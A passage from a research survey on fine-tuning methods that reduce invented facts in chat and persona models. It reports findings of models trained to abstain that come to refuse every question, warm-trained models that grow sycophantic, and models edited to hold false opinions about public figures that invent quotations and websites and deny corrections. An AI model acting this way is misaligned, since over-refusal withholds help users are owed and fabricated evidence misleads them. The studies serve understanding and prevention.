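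The effect is especially awkward for developers who fine-tune a persona, because they are often trying to add warmth and an easy conversational manner. If ratings rise after such training, developers can't tell from the ratings whether users like the new manner or the facts have improved. If the same ratings are used to build preference pairs, a friendly wrong answer could be ranked above a dry correct one.

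Giving users a way to check facts helps only some of them. Liao and Sundar found that verification tools can make people more sceptical. But Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, as some always did and others never did. A developer could still use ratings to judge tone, and take factual labels only from people who have read the source.

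## Which training methods reduce invented facts?

Fine-tuning can reduce invented facts by teaching a model to stay within a supplied text, to favour its own more accurate answers, or to say that it doesn't know. In one experiment, a model given preference training made 58 per cent fewer errors in biographies than a standard chat model. But in a direct comparison, giving a model documents to consult improved its accuracy about six times as much as the best training did. Rewarding models for declining to answer has also led some to refuse every question.

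### Staying within a supplied text

FaithDial's corrected conversations reduced fabrication in models that received only the right passage. A real product often retrieves several passages, and sometimes none of them contains the answer. Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues (2023) trained models for both situations in *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness*. They used conversations from FaithDial and a similar collection, TopiOCQA, and added four random passages to each correct one so that the model had to learn which to use. They also added 10 per cent more conversations in which all five passages were irrelevant and the target reply was always "Could you please clarify or rephrase the query?"

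The method, BeInfo, was tested on conversations from a third collection, DoQA. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, the similarity between replies and source passages rose from 67 to 80 out of 100. Similarity to the reference answers fell slightly, from 65.9 to 64.6.

Both scores come from comparing embeddings, so a model could raise the first by copying. Another measure, the share of a reply's words that appear in the source, is harder to interpret. It was exactly 100 per cent for all three sizes of model. If that is an average, it would mean that no model ever asked for clarification, since the passages would hardly contain the words of such a request. In a test on FaithDial, two untrained models scored exactly 0, which would mean that none of their words, not even "the", appeared in the source. In the human evaluation, which is better evidence, models of this size beat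 much larger untuned ones after further training on a small number of real customers' conversations.

The stock reply is also slightly misleading because it implies that the question was unclear, when the passages lack the answer. FaithDial's wizard instead says that the answer is missing.

Hallucination Aware Tuning, which Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-HAT*, developed for a news company, teaches by comparison:

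1. A detector trained on human labels finds unsupported content in a model's reply and describes the fault.
2. GPT-4 Turbo uses the description to rewrite the reply.
3. The detector checks the new version, and GPT-4 Turbo tries again if a fault remains.
4. DPO trains the model with the corrected reply as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one.

GPT-4 Turbo also rewrites borderline claims. In one example, a reply called an ale "popular among customers" because a single reviewer had recommended it.

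The researchers trained Qwen1.5-4B-Chat this way and tested it on 450 tasks, such as summarising a document. The table gives the percentage of replies with fabricated content.

| Who judged the replies | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 36.9 | 22.7 | 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3 | 41.3 | 19% |
| People | 34.4 | 25.7 | 25% |

The improvement is largest when measured by the detector, probably because the detector had approved the corrected replies used in training. The human figures are the most reliable, and by that measure a quarter of replies still contain fabrications. A simpler method, in which the untrained model tried once more whenever the detector flagged its reply, worked almost as well and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's figure to 44.2 per cent. But the second attempt doubles the generation time, and the user can't start reading until the check is complete.

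Song and colleagues noticed that their trained models tended to write less, which lowers the fabrication rate without making the model more careful. To discourage this, they deleted a random sentence from some corrected replies and used the shortened versions as the rejected replies. The resulting pairs made up 4,551 of the 19,721 preference pairs. Their benefit seems small. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the full method in 54.1 per cent of comparisons with a version that had neither these pairs nor the advice on borderline claims, and in 51.5 per cent of comparisons with a version that lacked only the advice.

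### Favouring a model's own accurate answers

A model without documents can only draw on what it has already learned, but its answers to the same question vary in accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation as training data. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. The researchers scored every text with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the reference. For each prompt, they compared every pair of texts, marked the one with the higher share of supported claims as better, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs without human labelling.

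A second version works without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The model answers 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If 15 of the 20 answers are "the cello", the score is 0.75. The score would also be 0.75 if 15 were "the violin", so this version can reward a consistent mistake.

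The next table shows the average number of true and false claims per text for Llama 2, tested on new people and medical conditions.

| Model | Biographies: true | False | Share true | Medical: true | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
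| DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

In biographies, 25.2 per cent of Llama 2 Chat's claims were false, compared with 10.5 per cent for a model trained using scores based on Wikipedia, a reduction of 58 per cent. In medical answers, the shares were 36.4 and 21.7 per cent, a reduction of 40 per cent.

These figures compare Llama 2 Chat, a general assistant, with models that the researchers trained from the base version of Llama 2 on only the task they were testing. When Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Llama 2 Chat itself, the error rate fell by a third in biographies and an eighth in medical answers. A developer who starts from a finished chat model should expect reductions closer to these.

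FActScore produced both the training scores and the test results, but human checks suggest that the improvement is real. People compared an earlier Llama model's biographies with Wikipedia and found 84.6 per cent of the facts correct after training, up from 58.2 per cent with supervised fine-tuning alone. However, GPT-4 rated the DPO-trained model less conversational than the supervised one in 31 of 40 comparisons, which would be a drawback for a chat persona.

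A model can raise its percentage of true claims by making fewer claims. The confidence-scored version's biographies were more accurate than Llama 2 Chat's but contained about eight fewer true claims each. The F1 measure described earlier accounts for this loss. If a user wants 20 true facts, the averages in the table give rough F1 scores of 0.84 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.68 for the confidence-scored version and 0.87 for the Wikipedia-scored one.

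### Why more accurate examples can do harm

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B would learn even more from answers better than any it could write unaided. They gave the model retrieved documents while it wrote some of the training biographies, then tested the trained models without documents.

| Model | Claims supported | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
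| Untrained | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Supervised, on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better biographies over its own worse ones | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on the biographies written with documents produced the least accurate models, even though those biographies were the most accurate training data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the biographies that the model had never learned. Training it to produce those facts without the documents teaches it to make claims it has no grounds for, much as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar facts.

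In the table, providing documents raised accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, while the best training method raised it by 2.5. Web search also made a large difference in HalluHard. Training can bring out what a model already knows, but it can't easily supply a fact the model never learned, such as a birthday. Models with documents can still need training. Song and colleagues' model was given the source material, yet people found fabrications in a third of its replies before training.

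Lin and colleagues then designed a method for a general assistant, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It first separates prompts that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Supervised training uses the model's own answers to the factual prompts and human answers to the rest. The model is then trained with DPO on both ordinary preference pairs and pairs ranked by accuracy.

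Ordinary preference training made biographies 22 per cent longer and added about eight false claims and three or four true ones to each. Only 42.3 per cent of the claims were supported. Training only on pairs of answers ranked by accuracy raised this to 47.1 per cent, but the model then won only 40.8 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary one on general instructions. FLAME reached 47.9 per cent on biographies and won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons. It therefore improved accuracy without making the model worse at general instructions, although more than half the claims were still unsupported.

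The researchers also tried leaving sentences such as "Of course" out of the fact check, an idea similar to Kamei and colleagues' filter for small talk. Accuracy fell from 45.0 to 42.9 per cent, probably because the classifier that picked out these sentences made too many mistakes.

### Removing or flagging unfamiliar facts

Many developers want to keep using human-written answers, which teach a model to be helpful. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tried two ways of making such answers safer to train on. Their method, UNIT, estimates how uncertain the model is about each claim in the training data from the probabilities the model gives to alternative wordings. One version removes the quarter of claims the model is most uncertain about and has a language model rewrite what remains.

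This raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 50.2 to 70.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on a full set of long answers. An LLM judge told to ignore truth rated the answers less informative, scoring them 10.0 instead of 15.6 on a scale where 50 means level with a baseline model. Qwen2.5 14B gained only 4.9 points in accuracy, perhaps because it already knew more of the material. Training made only three passes through the data, so unfamiliar facts can do harm sooner than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggested.

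The other version keeps the full answer and teaches the model to add a list of the claims it is unsure about. After a paragraph on Paris, for example, it might flag the population figure. These flags matched the model's measured uncertainty moderately well but were almost useless for finding errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, and got between 50 and 55 per cent. Random flags would score 50, and a model could reach 55 by flagging 30 per cent of its false claims and 20 per cent of its true ones. Even flags based directly on the uncertainty scores, with the best possible cut-off, rarely exceeded 65 per cent, so the uncertainty measure itself is a large part of the problem.

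*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, a method that discards whole training examples instead of single claims. NOVA samples several answers to each training instruction and treats the example as familiar if those answers agree with one another and with the target answer. It then combines this rating with a quality score. Llama 3 8B got 50.3 per cent of biography claims right after training on the highest-scoring 5 per cent of 52,002 examples, compared with 42.4 per cent after training on all of them.

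Much of the gain may come from using fewer, better examples, since rival methods that picked 5 per cent of the examples without considering familiarity reached about 48 per cent. On another version of the data, selecting by familiarity alone raised accuracy from 50.5 to 55.6 per cent but lowered the instruction-following score from 64.6 to 48.6.

### When is answering worth the risk?

A model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of inventing one. Reinforcement learning can encourage this by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for an error, as in a test that deducts points for errors. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is (1 + *c*)*p* − *c*. This is greater than the 0 for abstaining only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is one half for *c* = 1 and three quarters for *c* = 3. A model with a 60 per cent chance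 of being right should therefore answer when *c* = 1, where its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but abstain when *c* = 3, where it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this reward with *c* = 1 through GRPO, the algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests both TruthRL and its own method on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages.

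| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

TruthRL removed about four fifths of the wrong answers but also some of the correct ones. Trained with the same reward, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.0 per cent of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0 to 11.9 per cent.

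Gao and colleagues attribute this caution to the early stages of training, when a group of replies to a hard question often contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". Abstaining then always scores above the group's average, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find the right answers.

KARL's reward depends on whether any reply in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct replies earn 1, and both errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and errors lose 1. In the first stage of training, KARL rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so that abstaining has no advantage over a wrong guess. The second stage uses the changing reward throughout.

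KARL treats a question as answerable if even one of the model's replies is correct, which can happen by luck. If each reply has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, at least one of eight will be correct 57 per cent of the time, and abstaining will then be scored the same as an error. This should encourage some guessing, and training with KARL did produce more wrong answers than training with TruthRL. If each wrong answer cancels out *c* correct ones, KARL scores higher than TruthRL in this table only when *c* is below 1.5.

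### Models that refuse everything

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for an error at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, *r*, so the threshold becomes (1 + *r*)/2. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on medical questions with four possible answers. Before training, without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8 per cent right and Qwen 67.5 per cent.

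| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four answers is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all would do best to refuse every question once the threshold passed its overall accuracy. Granite's accuracy was between 37.5 and 50 per cent, and it began to refuse most questions when the threshold rose from the first figure to the second. Qwen's accuracy was above the highest threshold, and it kept answering most questions.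 A reward that suits one model can therefore make a less accurate one refuse most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to abstain if the model rarely does so beforehand. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. It began to abstain when Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers. In the best of these runs, wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent and correct ones from 46 to 35 per cent.

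More worryingly, a model may stop answering questions that it can answer easily. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how with a formula for the pressure that training puts on a single decision to answer:

$$\frac{dJ}{dv}=a(1-a)\Bigl[(1+c)\,p-c-\beta\,(v-v_0)\Bigr]$$

*J* is the training objective, and *a* is the probability that the model answers, written as the logistic function of a number *v*. The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering. The last part is the penalty for drifting from the starting value *v*₀, with β as its strength. Both are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so neither can do much to bring back a model that has almost stopped answering.

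If the model could learn a separate value of *v* for each question, it would keep answering the easy ones. But all questions share the same parameters, so when hard questions are common enough that answering everything loses points on average, their penalties push the model towards refusing easy questions too. Its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as this happens, which would look like progress to a developer watching the training curve.

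Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B using a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tested the model on 500 easy questions, which it got right at least 94 per cent of the time when they forced it to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would choose to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed only the hard questions' effect on the reward, the probability stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, but started answering again after more than 6,000.

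TruthRL did not collapse in this way, and Che and colleagues suggest its training data may have let the model earn points by answering. They also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of a developer's choice of *c*. When answers become rare, each group contains at most one answer, and GRPO rescales the rewards so that an error counts the same whatever its penalty. The effective threshold returns to 50 per cent, even if the developer chose *c* = 4.5 to set it at 82 per cent. This does not affect TruthRL, which already uses *c* = 1.

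Their remedy is to make the model answer every training question and report its confidence *q*, with the reward

$$R=\alpha Y+1-(Y-q)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence. It isn't enough without the first term, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, report zero confidence and earn the full 1 point. If its real chance of being right were 30 per cent, trying honestly would earn only 0.79 on average. With α = 2, the value in their experiments, honesty earns 1.39 and the trick still earns 1. The developer applies the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*) only after training, by hiding answers with too little confidence.

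With this reward, the 1.5B model answered about 80 per cent of questions, up from 47 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. However, the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activations and did not test whether a chat model could learn to state its confidence equally well in words. Wu and colleagues' results with written flags give some reason to doubt that it could.

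### From single questions to conversations

The abstention experiments so far all used single questions, and even then, what a model learns from one question format can transfer poorly to another. Gao and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that replaces the answers to uncertain training questions with "I don't know". After R-Tuning on NaturalQuestions, Llama abstained on 87.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and its correct answers fell from 81.7 to 10.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning transferred better, with 71.9 per cent correct for TruthRL and 80.0 per cent for KARL.

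In a conversation, a model also has to judge whether it has enough information to answer. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming tasks that a user reveals piece by piece. In most of the training conversations, the user eventually gave every piece, and the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In the rest, a piece was missing, and the model received a reward of 1 for abstaining. The conversations started short and grew longer as the model improved, because early in training it would almost never earn a reward in a long one.

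When instructions arrived in pieces instead of all at once, Qwen3 8B kept 62.6 per cent of its accuracy before training and 75.1 per cent afterwards. The share of unsolvable conversations it recognised rose from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised that share only to 49.0 per cent and left the proportion of accuracy kept almost unchanged.

Results depended heavily on the share of unsolvable conversations in the training data. Qwen3 1.7B performed well when that share was 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, the model abstained in 92.8 per cent of the unsolvable test conversations but kept only 27.4 per cent of its accuracy on the solvable ones.

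This method teaches a model to notice when the user hasn't supplied something it needs, such as a number for a calculation. Noticing that it never learned a fact is a different skill, and Li and colleagues leave factual conversations to future work. Si and colleagues designed NOVA mainly for single exchanges. Researchers could test whether training on single factual questions carries over to longer conversations by counting the invented claims in the trained model's replies over several turns, as HalluHard does.

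## What happens when a role and the facts conflict?

Models that play a character often use facts the character could not know, even when they can correctly state what the character knows. Training for character can also make a model less accurate. In one study, fine-tuning five models to sound warm raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, although a later study attributes much of this kind of loss to the training conversations. Very few experiments have trained a model for both character and accuracy and measured both. The closest one had mixed results.

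A model playing Julius Caesar has to withhold what it knows to stay in character if a user asks about computers, while one that has just given a false answer has to contradict itself to be accurate.

### Characters who know too much

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) use "character hallucination" to mean knowledge that doesn't fit a character's identity or era. They fine-tuned a separate seven-billion-parameter Llama model for each of nine characters, including Caesar, Beethoven and Hermione Granger. GPT-3.5 turned each character's profile, usually a Wikipedia page, into about 1,600 scenes with dialogue and private thoughts.

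Shao and colleagues also added a small number of "protective scenes", in which someone keeps asking the character about things it could not know. An ancient Roman asked to write Python code, for example, should be confused. They report that a few such scenes were enough for the models to feign ignorance when asked new questions of this kind.

Unlike abstention training, protective scenes teach a model to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but the character wouldn't, as with questions about computers. Many details in the other scenes are invented. For example, the harsh lessons Beethoven's father gave him come from Wikipedia, but GPT-3.5 made up the dialogue. The model therefore learns to present made-up conversations as the character's memories.

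Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, limit what a character knows without any further training. Their method, RoleFact, has four steps:

1. The model drafts a reply using a description of the character and relevant scenes from the script.
2. It splits the draft into single claims and checks each one against those scenes.
3. If the scenes don't support a claim, the model answers several times whether the story as a whole does.
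4. The claim stays if the share of "yes" answers reaches a threshold, and the model rewrites the reply without the claims that fail.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.6, so if the model answered five times, it would take at least three "yes" answers to keep a claim. A lower threshold lets the model use more of its own knowledge, which makes replies more informative but also introduces more errors.

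Researchers tested RoleFact on questions designed to mislead, such as one that asks Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. With GPT-3.5, it raised the share of claims supported by the story from 61 to 72 per cent, and the number of supported claims per reply hardly changed. A stricter version that allowed only claims found in the retrieved scenes reached 65 per cent and lost about a quarter of the supported claims. People also rated the stricter version lower for imitating the character's way of speaking, at 4.3 out of 7 compared with 5.3 for RoleFact, so in this test the more accurate version was also better at staying in character.

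RoleFact was less successful at stopping characters from knowing their own future. In interviews about particular scenes, such errors fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. Some errors may remain because the third step checks whether the story supports a claim, but not whether the event has happened yet. Harry Potter eventually learns the Patronus charm, so a reply in which first-year Harry talks about casting it could pass.

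### Recognising a boundary and keeping to it

A model playing a character might reveal too much because it doesn't realise that something is outside the character's knowledge, or because it realises this and answers anyway. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *CHARM*. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They asked each model whether its character knew of something, such as a modern invention or a person from another fictional world. In a separate conversation, they asked a multiple-choice question about the same thing, for which the right choice was to decline to answer.

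| Model | Declined to answer | Recognised the boundary | Did neither | Recognised it but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.5% | 62.6% | 15.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 86.9% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1% | 87.8% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 94.1% | 10.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 91.3% | 8.9% | 72.1% |

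In all six models, most failures came after the model had recognised the boundary. But the right answer to the first kind of question was always "no", so a model that tends to say no would seem to understand its character well. Declining was always right for the second kind, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on that kind.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the models had the knowledge behind their correct out-of-character answers. They asked each model about the same person or character again while it played that role. For five of the six models, between 78 and 100 per cent of the correct out-of-character answers passed this check, so the models had the knowledge and failed to withhold it. Failure to withhold knowledge explains only a small part of GPT-4o's failures. GPT-4o gave a correct out-of-character answer in only 60 of the analysed cases, but its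 failure rate implies several hundred failures, so most of its out-of-character answers were apparently also wrong.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies secrets that appear in the model's own prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character who overhears them doesn't speak Spanish, and a companion asks what they said. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a description of which languages the character knows.

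Zhang wrote 480 such scenes and gave each one a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, such as another object in another place. This makes it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

$$D = I(\text{own fact}) - I(\text{twin's fact})$$

Each *I* is 1 if the reply mentions that fact and 0 if it doesn't, and Zhang averages *D* over many replies. If 75 per cent of replies mention their own scene's fact and 5 per cent mention the twin's, the average is 70 percentage points. A model that guesses without using the secret should mention both facts equally often and score zero.

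Across 11 open-weight models, characters scored 67 points for speech they could not understand and 72 for speech they could not hear. When asked directly, most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive. One character complained of not understanding a word, then added that the speakers had mentioned a parking lot. The secrets also affected where characters chose to search. Changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose the second.

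Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored no more than 9 points in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points for speech in an unknown language, but its score fell to 3 with more reasoning effort. These models still used what their characters were allowed to know in about 99 per cent of replies, so they weren't just refusing to answer. *CHARM* has no comparable check.

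Some of this good behaviour depended on the prompt's layout. Zhang found that Gemma 4 31B used none of the unheard speech with one layout of the scene's data but scored 62 points with another. Changing four features of the prompt at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. A model that passes in one game could therefore fail in another that describes its scenes differently.

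The most reliable remedy was to show the model only what the character perceives. For example, the model might read that Alex appears to put something away, rather than that Alex hid a key in the basement. This lowered the open-weight models' average score from 60.7 points to zero, and they used permitted information as often as before. Deleting the event also protected the secret, but the characters then mentioned the visible part of the event in only 32 per cent of replies, compared with 100 per cent.

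This remedy only works for information that a developer can remove from the prompt. A model that plays Caesar learned about Python in training, so it still needs something like protective scenes or RoleFact's check.

### Does a warm manner cost accuracy?

A friendly manner shouldn't require a model to pretend ignorance, so in principle a model could be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail, but also to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. The instructions are in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic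 makes them less reliable* (2025).

After fine-tuning on these replies, the models' error rates rose on all four tests: by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.) The gap between the warm models and the originals also depended on what else the user said.

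| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, though Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not alone cause a large increase in errors.

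Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They prepared three versions of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations. The first kept the original replies, the second made every reply warm, and the third adapted the tone to the subject. They then fine-tuned three models of about eight billion parameters on each version. The table averages their results over the three models.

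| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone adapted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −3.3 | +5.0 | +20.3 |

The figures are changes in percentage points from the models before fine-tuning. On the first three tests, the original replies did about as much harm as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think the main problem is that casual multi-turn conversations differ greatly from the short factual questions in the tests.

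Their control models were trained on the original replies, which came from older versions of ChatGPT. Rewriting could have improved the text in the other two sets. If so, the control models had worse examples, which would hide some of the harm from warmth. The cold version doesn't share this weakness. Two of the tests were also multiple choice, which leaves a model little room to soften an answer or agree with a sad user, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest losses in those situations.

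The two studies can both be right about the models they tested. Small models seem to lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning on these conversations. For larger models, the cold control is good evidence that warmth itself causes some of the loss, particularly when a user is sad or mistaken. A developer should therefore compare a model trained on a new persona with one trained on the same conversations in a neutral style, and test both with upset and mistaken users.

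### Evidence for a false position

Training can also change the positions that a model attributes to real people. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 documented opinions of 261 American public figures and tried to reverse them one at a time. One method they used, ROME, finds the layer that stores a fact and changes that layer's weights. Another, FT-M, fine-tunes a single layer.

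A judge gave each reply 0 points if it didn't state the false opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion without consistent evidence, and 2 if it also supported the opinion with evidence. Ordinary edits scored about 1. Llama 3.1 usually stated the new opinion and stopped, while Mistral sometimes went on to contradict it. For example, after an edit to make it say that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, Mistral added that she advocates gun control.

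The edited models could supply evidence when asked, and Cao and colleagues used this to make the edits more convincing. They edited an opinion, asked the model for supporting evidence, and then edited the model again to produce both the opinion and the evidence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1.

| Edit | False opinion, when asked | False opinion, when challenged | True opinions of the same person |
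|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.73 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| ROME with evidence | 1.64 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| FT-M with evidence | 1.90 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

All three columns use the scale from 0 to 2, but the last one shows scores for opinions that should have stayed the same. After the second edit, the models invented quotations, websites and news reports. When a user objected that Harris is well known for supporting higher taxes on the wealthy, Llama denied it and cited a website and a campaign statement.

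Here, greater consistency meant more fabrication. The first edit produced a falsehood without support, which a reader might question, and the second produced one with supporting evidence. The evidence also made the models somewhat more resistant to challenge, though less reliably. With Mistral, the score under challenge rose only from 0.98 to 1.05 for ROME and did not rise for FT-M.

The edits barely changed scores on tests of mathematics and common sense, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. It is easier to see in the last column of the table, which shows that reversing one opinion badly damaged the model's account of the same person's other opinions, even with the improved method.

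These were deliberate attacks on single facts, and ordinary persona training is much less targeted. But a developer who trains a model to take a stance using examples with invented sources, like some of the preference pairs in PoliTune, could accidentally teach it the same habit.

### When consistency protects an error

Training a model to always agree with its earlier replies gives it an incentive to defend false ones. This incentive could be strong under Abdulhai and colleagues' line-to-line score, which gives a reply 0 if it conflicts with any earlier one. Suppose a model makes a false claim in its first reply, and the user returns to the subject in each of the next three turns. If the model corrects the claim in its second reply and repeats the correction in the third and fourth, all three replies score 0.

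| When the model corrects the claim | Second reply | Third reply | Fourth reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the second reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the third reply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| In the fourth reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sooner the model corrects itself, the lower its score, because every true reply conflicts with the original error. Abdulhai and colleagues did not use this score as a training reward, but doing so would teach the model not to admit mistakes.

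Models may do something similar even without such a reward. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that were hard to answer without working through several steps. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

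When the researchers checked the models' false justifications in this way, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own and GPT-4 87 per cent. The researchers suggest that a wrong first word led the models to invent claims consistent with it. Asking the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but an early mistake in the reasoning could still lead to others.

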